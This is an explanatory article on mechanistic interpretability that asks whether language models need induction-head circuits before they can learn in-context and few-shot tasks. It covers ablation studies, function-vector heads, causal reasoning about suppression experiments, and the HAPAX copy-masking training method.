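# Testing whether a neural network needs one internal circuit before it can learn a capability

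## Circuits, training curves and in-context learning

A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs fit its training data, so nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure, and they often describe what they find as circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some circuits form within a short stretch of training, and a new capability sometimes appears soon afterwards. This order suggests that the network needed the circuit before it could learn the capability, but does not prove it, because another change in the network could have produced both. Researchers can test this by changing training so that the circuit forms weakly or not at all, and then checking whether the capability still develops.

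### Loss, checkpoints and training curves

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the usual training task, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible continuation. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next:

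$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model assigned that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if it assigned 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss on a batch of text.

Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A training curve plots some measurement across these checkpoints. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which introduced the copy-suppressing training method HAPAX, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint every 100 steps of a 19,900-step run. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small models, but only 14 or 15 for each of six larger ones. If a circuit and a capability both appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers cannot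 tell from the curve which appeared first.

An average loss can also fall smoothly while individual abilities change abruptly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for safety researchers to study how circuits develop in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If a hazardous capability can appear after a little more training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model. A circuit that forms before the capability might serve as an early warning. A reliable association between the two would be enough for a warning, but blocking the circuit would prevent the capability only if the capability depended on it. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, since researchers analysed a finished mechanism and then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

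### Attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position and update it through a series of layers. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. Both add their outputs to the position's vector, called the residual stream, and later layers take the total as input. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's output and leave the others in place.

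A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it may read from, which in these models means the current position and all earlier ones. The fit between the query and the keys determines a set of attention weights that sum to one. The head then adds up other vectors from those positions, called values, in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the residual stream. One set of parameters controls where the head attends, and a separate set controls what it passes on. A diagram of a circuit shows components such as heads, with arrows for the information that flows between them.

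### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has read the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, and must predict the next token. C followed the earlier B, so C is a reasonable prediction. Transformers commonly develop a circuit of two attention heads, in different layers, that makes this prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and writes information about that token into the current position's vector. The vector at position 3 then contains information about its own token, C, and the previous token, B.

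In a later layer, the induction head operates at position 5, where the current token is B. Its query matches keys that mark a preceding B. Position 3 has such a key, so the head attends mostly to that position and retrieves the information about C. Its output raises the logit of C, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This last step, inductive copying, makes the token that followed B last time more likely to follow it again.

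The circuit needs two layers because a single head computes its attention between two positions only from what those positions already contain. Without the earlier head's mark, nothing at position 3 would indicate that B came before it. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. The rule differs from a memorised table of common word pairs because it does not depend on which tokens A, B and C are. It can also produce wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues give an anecdotal example from a *Harry Potter* passage in which "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice. The model's prediction of the first "Mrs Potter" got worse during the part of training when induction heads formed.

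The two-head account captured most of what the heads did in small two-layer models, though the induction head's behaviour was richer than the textbook rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account in a comment published alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or else to the first token, recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

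### The prefix-matching score

Circuits are hard to identify from the weights of a large model, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens matter because in ordinary prose a model may predict a repeated phrase from its general knowledge of the language.

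The prefix-matching score measures the first part. Şahin and colleagues take $s$ random tokens and repeat them, leaving off the last: $r_1 r_2 \dots r_s r_1 r_2 \dots r_{s-1}$. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the score is

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from position $s+i$, in the second copy, to position $i+1$, in the first. Position $s+i$ holds the token $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that came after $r_i$ the first time.

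With $s = 4$ the sequence is $r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_1 r_2 r_3$, and the sum has three terms. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Current position | Position that holds the continuation | Weight, induction head | Weight, previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ($r_1$) | 2 ($r_2$) | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 6 ($r_2$) | 3 ($r_3$) | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 7 ($r_3$) | 4 ($r_4$) | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.02 |

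The induction head's score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. The circuit also depends on the previous-token head, but that head scores only 0.02 because its attention goes to the immediately preceding position, which the formula doesn't include. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.17 on this sequence, the mean of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. With $s = 25$ it would score about 0.03, so longer sequences separate matching from diffuse attention more clearly.

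A head can have a high prefix-matching score without copying much. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. When a text contained the same passage in several languages, this head attended to the corresponding words and helped to translate them. A more direct test of copying is to transplant a head's output into a run on altered text and see whether the right token becomes more probable. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this for every head in Llama-2-7b in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Their causal measure correlated with an attention-based matching score at r = 0.63, so attention is a useful but imperfect guide to which heads copy.

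### Extractive and abstractive tasks

In-context learning occurs when a model uses material in its input to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers have measured it by how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its beginning. They have also used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains several worked examples of a task and then a new case for the model to complete.

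Few-shot tasks can be extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the model must pick the answer out of the input. Şahin and colleagues give the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is "pen", the first word of its list. In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that it cannot simply select from the input. Their example is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the answer is "Cairo".

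The induction circuit cannot supply "Cairo" because the word does not appear earlier in the prompt for it to copy. An abstractive task can therefore help test whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn something else. Extraction also differs from inductive copying. In the list prompt, the current token is a colon and "foil" came after the previous colon, so literal induction would favour "foil" over the correct "pen". A model may therefore need more than the simple circuit even when the answer appears in the prompt.

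### Function-vector heads

Performance on abstractive tasks appears to depend heavily on a different group of attention heads, called function-vector heads. The output of such a head encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. Todd, Li and colleagues found these heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) by patching, which means replacing a component's output in one run with an output recorded elsewhere.

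They began with prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its recorded average. For a head with average output $\bar{a}$, a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and a correct answer $y$, the effect is

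$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

A large positive value means that the head's output restored task information that the shuffling had destroyed. Todd and colleagues repeated the calculation for every head and averaged the results over many tasks. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 448 attention heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects.

A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. Adding the vector to GPT-J's internal state, with no examples in the prompt, raised mean accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The test included only questions that the model could already answer when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector could trigger.

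Function-vector heads can resemble induction heads because they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. But some of them did not show the induction pattern when Todd and colleagues tested them on other text with repeated tokens. Researchers identify induction heads by their attention and copying on random sequences, and function-vector heads by their causal effect on a demonstrated task. A single head can pass both tests.

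### Test-time ablation

To find out whether a trained model uses a component, researchers commonly remove it and see what the model does worse. In test-time ablation, they delete or overwrite the component's output while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. Olsson and colleagues set the contribution of one head at a time to zero and compared the method to knocking out a gene. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average on unrelated text, which removes information specific to the current input but keeps the output at a typical value.

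The results depend on the task. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all of the drop in loss from extra context came from induction heads. Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated the heads that copy single tokens in Llama-2-7b and tested it on lists of words. The model failed to copy nonsense tokens but could still translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms. It did worse on those three tasks when they ablated a separate group of heads that copy whole words by meaning, which they call concept induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, another of their four models. The two findings are compatible, because copying exact repetitions lowers the loss on ordinary text but doesn't help with translation.

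Neither experiment can establish what the models needed in order to learn. If a capability survives the ablation of a circuit, the circuit may still have been necessary earlier in training, when it could have helped form other components that later took over its work. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. If ablation destroys the capability, the finished model relies on the circuit, but a model that lacked the circuit from the start might have learned another way to do the same work. Ablation after training can't test this because the model is no longer learning.

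Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint would show when the model began to rely on the circuit and when it stopped. It would not show whether the model needed the circuit to learn the capability, because the circuit formed normally in the run that produced those checkpoints. Testing that requires a training run in which the circuit's formation is disrupted.

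## Stating the claim: what it means for one circuit to be a prerequisite

The proposal that language models need induction heads before they can learn from context began as an observation about timing. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and tracked the token-loss difference, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. A larger value means extra context helps the model more. In models with more than one layer, the value stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed while the value was rising.

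The change was visible in the overall loss, which briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which do not form induction heads in the standard architecture, did not show this faster drop and gained little from extra context. Olsson and colleagues also looked for outside causes. The window did not match any scheduled change in training settings, and the same transition occurred when they trained some of the small models on a different dataset.

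They also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, including tasks less literal than copying. In one example, a head that copied random sequences in a 40-layer model also handled a simple classification task. The prompt contained lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. However, the right number had already appeared in the prompt, so the example does not extend to abstractive tasks.

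Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They were also more confident that induction heads explained the sudden gain in in-context learning than that these heads explained in-context learning at the end of training. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving as training continues, so a model may need additional mechanisms just to maintain a gap of 0.4 nats.

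### Which heads a finished model uses

The token-loss difference measures how much context helps on ordinary text. Learning a task from a few worked examples is a different ability, and it may depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and one Llama 2 model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

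Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head two scores. The induction score is a version of the prefix-matching score, and the function-vector score is the patching effect that Todd and colleagues used to find function-vector heads. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, the two groups did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

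Because of this correlation, some of the heads with the highest induction scores may also carry information about the task, and any loss of accuracy after their removal could come from that second role. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In the plain version, they ablated the heads that ranked highest on one score. In the version with exclusion, they ablated the highest-ranked induction heads but skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and when ablating function-vector heads they skipped any in the top 2% for induction. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time and used randomly chosen heads as a baseline.

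They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten worked examples in each prompt. They identified the function-vector heads using a separate set of 26 tasks, so that a head's score did not come from the tasks used to test its removal.

In the plain version, ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than ablating random heads. With exclusion, most of the effect of ablating induction heads disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads that were not induction heads still lowered it substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model their effects were similar.

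The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. A claim that induction heads are necessary for "in-context learning" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how in-context learning is measured.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer transformer of 3 billion parameters with a grown model and a looped model. The grown model began with a few layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones. The looped model applied the same block of layers several times. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same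 order. Ablating the heads with high induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important.

### Induction heads that became function-vector heads

Even if function-vector heads account for most of a finished model's few-shot performance, induction heads may still be connected to it, since they appear earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores continued to rise until the end of training.

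Many of the heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, comparable to those of heads that stayed specialised in induction. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that shifted from function-vector to induction.

One of two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, a model first learns the simpler copying mechanism, and some heads then develop into the more effective one. Three observations support this conjecture. Heads changed from induction to function-vector heads but not the reverse, function-vector heads appeared later, and they were in slightly deeper layers. But the conjecture does not fully explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

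In the other conjecture, a function-vector head still performs induction but combines it with some additional mechanism. Its induction score falls because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. The conjecture is harder to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially.

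Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction may help a model learn the function-vector mechanism. They suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

In Yin and Steinhardt's results, however, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads had measurable scores. They suggest that induction heads may have produced the initial rise and function-vector heads the later improvement. The early rise might not reflect abstractive ability at all. They drew their tasks from a collection that mixes extractive and abstractive ones, and better copying could raise an average over both.

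### Five claims that fit these observations

A statement such as "language models need induction heads for few-shot learning" can mean several things. One is that a finished model uses the circuit, so removing it makes the model perform worse. Test-time ablation checks this directly. The claim applies to a particular model at a particular point in training, and results from Kapl and colleagues suggest that it can hold for one model but not for another trained on the same data. Barez and colleagues distinguish this claim from the stronger one that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop.

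A developmental prerequisite is a circuit that must form during training before a given capability can develop. Taken literally, calling a circuit a prerequisite is a claim about every possible model, including architectures nobody has built. A testable claim must be limited to particular models and training conditions. One example is that transformers with about a billion parameters cannot learn abstractive few-shot tasks within 20,000 steps of training on ordinary text unless induction heads form first. The claim must also specify how strong the heads need to be, because a few weak ones might be enough.

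Şahin and colleagues consider a version of the claim in which the prerequisite is the sudden rise in prefix matching, not just the presence of induction heads. If the heads formed slowly and the capability still developed, the sudden rise would be unnecessary, but the heads might still be necessary.

A weaker claim is that in ordinary training, models usually form induction heads first and build the later capability on them. They could still learn the capability another way if induction heads were prevented from forming. The conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads fits this weaker claim. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which suggests that one can develop without first performing induction. However, these heads developed in models that contained induction heads elsewhere, and may have benefited from them.

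The circuit might also speed up learning without determining whether the capability eventually develops. Kapl and colleagues show how a difference in speed can look like a difference in ability, though they did not suppress a circuit. They trained several models on an image-classification task in which the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the models had to use the examples in context to find the answer. The grown and looped models learned the task earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model, but all the configurations had reached almost 100% accuracy by one million steps. If training had stopped soon after the faster models succeeded, the ordinary model would have appeared unable to learn the task.

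Finally, the circuit and the capability might have a common cause, perhaps in the training data. Training on repetitive text rewards copying, and some of the same text might also teach a model to infer a task from examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample influenced the induction heads in four small Pythia models, the largest with 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models while preventing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, from updating the weights. Induction heads formed later or more weakly, whereas excluding the same number of random samples had little effect. Repeating the influential samples made the heads form sooner.

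In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads, which Chen and colleagues interpret as direct causal evidence that the two are functionally linked. Their experiment does show that the selected data affect the heads. But those samples contained highly repetitive material, such as LaTeX and XML, which could have improved in-context learning without involving the heads. The heads could therefore be a prerequisite for in-context learning, or the data could have affected both separately. The induction scores also reached similar final levels whether Chen and colleagues removed or repeated the samples, so the intervention mostly changed how quickly the heads formed.

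The common cause could instead be a component that the circuit and the capability share. Olsson and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that the transition might be when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, an ability that could support induction heads and many other mechanisms.

Previous-token heads are a more specific candidate. They supply the information that an induction head matches on, but they may also have other uses, such as combining pieces of words. To test whether this information alone could produce prefix matching, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads in a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the random model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the score of a strong induction head, but it suggests that some prefix matching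 can arise as a by-product of a component the model learned for another reason.

Other evidence suggests that an induction head can form without learning elsewhere in the network. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer whose training reduces to changes in 19 quantities, three of which implement an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. No hidden shared cause is therefore needed to explain the head in that model. The result does not show whether other capabilities in a full language model would reuse parts of the same circuit.

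Some of these claims can be true together. For example, a finished model may use a circuit that also sped up its learning. If a circuit is a prerequisite for a capability, ordinary training must form that circuit before the model can learn the capability. The common-cause account conflicts more directly with the prerequisite claim because, in the pure form of that account, the circuit contributes nothing to the capability's development.

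### A causal diagram of the experiment

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In a suppression experiment, the main variables are the training change, the circuit and the capability. One arrow runs from the training change to the circuit. A second runs from the circuit to the capability, and this is the arrow the experiment is meant to test.

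The training change can also affect the capability directly. Suppose researchers suppress copying by leaving some token positions out of the loss. The model then receives less training signal, which may make it worse at tasks unrelated to copying. The change could also help with some tasks, for instance if the model no longer copies an answer from the examples when it should produce a new one.

If the effects simply add up, the change in the capability is

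$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{through the circuit}} + \Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

An experiment that compares only the final accuracy of two models measures the total effect. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, the loss of the circuit could account for all 10 points or none of them. It could also have lowered accuracy by 20 points while the direct effect raised it by 10. Unchanged accuracy does not guarantee that the circuit was irrelevant, because a harmful effect through the circuit and a helpful direct effect can cancel.

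Direct effects are a realistic concern because changes to training data often affect more than their target. Barez and colleagues describe a study of memorised personal information in which deleting some people's details could make a model memorise more of the details that remained. In the same setting, adding one person's information increased the memorisation of other people's by about 7.5 times.

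Researchers can estimate part of the direct effect with a control that makes a similar change without targeting the circuit. Şahin and colleagues, for example, trained a model with the same number of positions masked in each text, but chosen at random. This control accounts for the amount of missing training signal, but not for what the model would have learned from the particular positions that the main intervention masks.

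The common-cause claim adds a variable to the diagram, with one arrow to the circuit and another to the capability. Repetitive data could be this variable. The circuit and the capability would then appear together in ordinary training even if no arrow connected them. If an intervention acts only on the circuit, the common cause can still produce the capability. Removing repetitive data, however, acts on the common cause itself and may weaken both the circuit and the capability. This is why the results of Chen and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations.

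### What each claim predicts

The middle column of the table assumes that researchers suppress the circuit throughout training and that doing so does not directly affect the capability. The last column gives one way a real experiment could produce a misleading result.

| Claim | Prediction for the capability when researchers suppress the circuit | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model uses the circuit | No definite prediction, because a model that never had the circuit may learn a substitute | Researchers may mistake a substitute for evidence that the ordinary model never used the circuit |
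| No model of the specified kind can learn the capability without the circuit | It does not develop, even with more training within the stated limit | A weak remnant of the circuit may be enough to support the capability |
| Ordinary training passes through the circuit | It develops by another route, perhaps using different components | The other route may take longer than the experiment lasts |
| The circuit speeds up learning | It develops later and may eventually reach the usual level | A short run may make a delay look like a permanent failure |
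| The circuit and the capability have a common cause | It develops normally, because the common cause is still present | The intervention may also remove the common cause, so that both fail |

Learning a substitute for the circuit is called compensation, and it affects the first and third rows differently. Compensation is consistent with the claim that an ordinary finished model uses the circuit. If the circuit merely forms along the way during ordinary training, we should expect compensation. If the circuit is a prerequisite, compensation should be impossible within the limits of the claim.

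### Why timing and test-time ablation cannot decide between them

The same training curves can be consistent with all the developmental claims in the table. Induction heads must appear first if they are a prerequisite, but they should also appear first if they are merely the usual route to the capability or if they speed up its development. If the same data leads to both the circuit and the capability, the circuit can also appear first because it is easier to learn. More frequent checkpoints would establish the order more precisely but would not rule out any of these explanations.

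Repeating the observation in more models has a similar limit. Olsson and colleagues argued that the two sudden changes were very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. This is a good reason to reject coincidence, but the changes could still have a common cause, since transformers trained on similar text could all share it.

If a capability reliably appears before a circuit, that can count against the circuit being a prerequisite, but the apparent order depends on how each is measured. Barez and colleagues discuss grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, the circuit that solves new problems grows gradually while accuracy on those problems stays near chance. Accuracy then rises sharply as the network completes the circuit and loses the components that memorised the training examples.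 Using test accuracy to date the circuit would therefore place it much too late. The choice of metric can also distort the timing, since the proportion of exactly correct answers may jump while the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly.

Test-time ablation cannot separate the claims because it tests a finished model without showing how the model's heads developed. The exclusion rule used by Yin and Steinhardt illustrates this limit. A head that began as an induction head and became one of the strongest function-vector heads counts as a function-vector head in the finished model, so they do not remove it when they ablate induction heads. This is sensible for finding out which heads the model uses now, but it leaves in place the heads whose history suggested a developmental link.

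A small effect from ablation is also hard to interpret because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, removing one head can understate its importance if another head does similar work.

Changing when the circuit forms provides stronger evidence than observation alone. Olsson and colleagues used a "smeared key" architecture that made induction heads easier to form, and in-context learning improved earlier in training in models with two or more layers. But a prerequisite claim also implies that a model will not learn the capability if the circuit fails to form, and an architecture that helps the circuit form cannot test this.

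## Choosing how to suppress the circuit during training

Researchers can suppress induction heads directly by penalising their attention pattern or resetting their weights. They can also change the data or the loss so that copying no longer helps the model fit its training text.

Şahin and colleagues tried direct methods before they settled on HAPAX. They abandoned both because the models kept learning to copy.

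### Penalising the attention pattern

One method added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_L N_H}\sum_{l=1}^{N_L}\sum_{h=1}^{N_H}\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)$$

Here $N_L$ is the number of layers, $N_H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, Şahin and colleagues computed the score on random repeated sequences, which they ran through the model separately from its training text. The model overfitted to these sequences, and on natural language it still showed the attention pattern and copied.

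They then computed the penalty on the training text itself. This lowered the prefix-matching score on both natural text and random sequences, but the model could still copy random sequences at both reported values of $\lambda$. Its heads had learned to attend to a neighbouring position. In the sequence A B C A B, a head at position 5 could attend to position 4 instead of position 3, which holds C. This would work because previous-token heads would already have written information about C into position 4.

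The penalty had therefore lowered the prefix-matching score without removing the behaviour, so anyone who checked only that score would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Penalising attention to position 4 as well might not help, because information about C can also reach later positions. Each position added to the penalty would also penalise more attention unrelated to copying. However, a similar penalty did suppress syntactic attention in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, so evasion is not inevitable.

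### Resetting the heads

Şahin and colleagues also tried reinitialising any head with new random weights when its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training, counting every head that scored above 0.25. Many of the extra heads may have been weak, since any head that passed 0.3 was reset, but the resets did not stop heads from learning to match prefixes.

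In another version, they also reset these heads' optimiser state, the running record of past gradients that helps determine how far each weight moves. Training stalled, and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

Resetting a head also makes a test of necessity less reliable, because replacing its weights with random ones may destroy something unrelated to induction that the later capability needs.

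Both direct methods left the training text unchanged, so it still rewarded copying. Şahin and colleagues concluded that models trained on the same data tend to converge on similar solutions for copying, and that changing the incentive was better.

### Which kinds of repetition produce induction heads

Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, but not all repetition helps induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) distinguishes how often a model could copy (frequency) from how often copying would be right (reliability). Frequency is the proportion of tokens at which a token A reappears after an earlier A was followed by B. Reliability is the proportion of those cases in which B follows again.

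One study generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of English web pages, varied the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs in the second half of each sequence, and trained a separate small model on each of 60 combinations. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed only when both values were high enough, and reliability mattered more. The heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

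Aoyama and colleagues summarised the boundary with a fitted curve:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, the strongest head has a fitted score of 0.5. Copying must be right about 89% of the time if a repeat is possible at 1% of positions, about 37% of the time at 10% of positions, and about 16% at 90%, according to the formula. These numbers come from two-layer models with a context of 64 tokens, so they should not be read as thresholds for larger language models.

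Repetition also had little effect unless each token gave some information about the next. In another set of artificial texts, Aoyama and colleagues drew each token independently of the one before it and then added repeated pairs. The prefix-matching measure detected no induction heads, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed some partial copying. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if tokens also fell into categories with similar behaviour and their overall frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. A researcher who reduces repetition only slightly below an estimated threshold therefore cannot be confident that the heads will not form.

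The same approach worked on natural text. Aoyama and colleagues selected training passages so that different proportions contained a repeated pair, while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. Less repetition produced weaker induction heads but did not reliably change when they appeared. When 30% of the passages contained repeated pairs, no induction heads formed during training on 1 billion tokens.

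Shortening the context also reduced repetition, and models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. This would be a poor way to test few-shot learning, because a prompt with several examples would hardly fit. Filtering out repetitive passages has a less obvious drawback, since it could also remove a shared cause of both the heads and the capability.

Batch size and context length need to stay fixed for another reason. In models ranging from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads would appear from these two settings alone:

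$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$N$ is the number of training tokens seen by that point, $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch, and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens with a batch of 16, and about 170 million with a batch of 128. An intervention that also changed the batch size could therefore seem to delay induction heads when it had only changed the training schedule. The formula can also help determine how long a run must last before the absence of these heads is informative.

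### The HAPAX mask

In HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues keep repeated text in the input but use loss masking to leave chosen token positions out of the training loss. The model can still attend to the masked tokens when it predicts later ones. The name HAPAX comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The rule masks a token if the same token has already followed the same preceding token in the current context. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the set of masked positions is

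$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : \text{there is an } i \text{ with } 1 < i < j \text{ and } (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\,\}$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all other positions, the HAPAX loss is the average loss over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This example treats each word in the sentence "the cat saw the cat and the dog saw the bird" as one token. The table begins at the second word because the first has nothing before it.

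| Position | Word | Preceding word | What had followed that word earlier | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cat | the | nothing | yes |
| 3 | saw | cat | nothing | yes |
| 4 | the | saw | nothing | yes |
| 5 | cat | the | cat | no |
| 6 | and | cat | saw | yes |
| 7 | the | and | nothing | yes |
| 8 | dog | the | cat | yes |
| 9 | saw | dog | nothing | yes |
| 10 | the | saw | the | no |
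| 11 | bird | the | cat, dog | yes |

The mask drops only the second "cat" and the last "the" from the loss. The second "saw" still counts because it now follows "dog". Şahin and colleagues note that the first token of a repeated phrase always stays in the loss, since an induction head has no earlier pair from which to predict it.

Şahin and colleagues applied the rule to a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia architecture and training settings. The rule masked 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%), excluding them from the loss. The Vanilla model trained on the same text with every token included in the loss.

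### What the mask teaches

An induction head would have predicted the wrong word at positions 6, 8 and 11 of the example, but these positions still count toward the loss because the rule drops a position only when copying would have been correct. The remaining positions therefore include the cases where copying fails but none where it succeeds, which changes what the model should learn to predict. Şahin and colleagues do not give the calculation below, but it follows from their definition of the loss.

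Suppose the current token has appeared earlier in the context, followed by B but never by C or D. In the training text, the next token is then B with probability 0.6, C with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.1. An ordinary model minimizes its expected loss by predicting these probabilities.

Under HAPAX, the position drops out whenever the next token is B. If we ignore the division by $|\mathcal{U}|$, the expected loss in this situation is

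$$-0.3\log p_C - 0.1\log p_D$$

The three predicted probabilities must still sum to one. Any probability on B takes probability away from C and D without lowering the loss, so the best value of $p_B$ is zero. The model should then divide its probability between C and D in proportion to how often they occur:

$$p_B = 0,\qquad p_C = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1} = 0.75,\qquad p_D = \frac{0.1}{0.3+0.1} = 0.25$$

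Dividing by $|\mathcal{U}|$ could shift the balance between C and D slightly if one tended to occur in sequences with more masked positions. B would stay at zero because it never contributes to the loss.

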